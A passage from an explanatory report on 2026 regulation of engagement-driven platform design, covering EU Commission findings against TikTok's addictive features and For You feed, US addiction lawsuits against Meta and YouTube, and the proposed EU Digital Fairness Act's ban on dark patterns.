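| Consumer law on misleading practices | False or misleading claims by businesses | Consumers |

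The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their systems create. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has reached three preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

The first, in February, concerned addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that features such as infinite scrolling can put people on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July, the Commission found that TikTok had failed to protect children's privacy (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok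 violates its digital rule book*). That finding is relevant to engagement only because it could limit who sees children's videos.

The November 6 finding most directly concerns the recommender's objective. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this harmful to minors and vulnerable adults, and says TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

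Liu, Hu and colleagues used a copy of YouTube to test rabbit holes in which political videos became more extreme. The Commission is concerned about repetition, and about people who may already be unwell, so the experiments don't contradict its case.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that meaningful change needs binding design rules. A duty to reduce risk leaves a platform a lot of discretion over how to comply. For example, TikTok might satisfy the European Commission by limiting how many videos about sadness appear in a row, while still maximising viewing time for everything else.

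American plaintiffs have focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling, because US law mostly protects platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and repeated losses could make some features too expensive to keep.

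The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case that was largely about whether the company had misled the public about the dangers to children on its platforms. A company can reduce its legal risk from such claims by being more honest about its product, without changing how it ranks posts.

The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty obligations. It would prohibit "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a false claim that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times'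 *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the final law could be quite different.

Such rules might not cover a false title on an ordinary news video, because consumer law deals with how businesses treat customers and the viewer isn't buying anything. The proposal's provisions on addictive features matter more for engagement. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would let people turn these features off. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances in the proposal but calls for parts of the text to be clarified or improved.

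The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That figure, about €30 per person in the EU, covers everything from subscriptions to online games, so the share due to less compulsive viewing may be small. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. Meta's experience with like counts supports the objection. If people responded to autoplay settings in the same way, fewer than one in a hundred would turn autoplay off themselves, but about a third might leave it off if the law required platforms to have it off by default.
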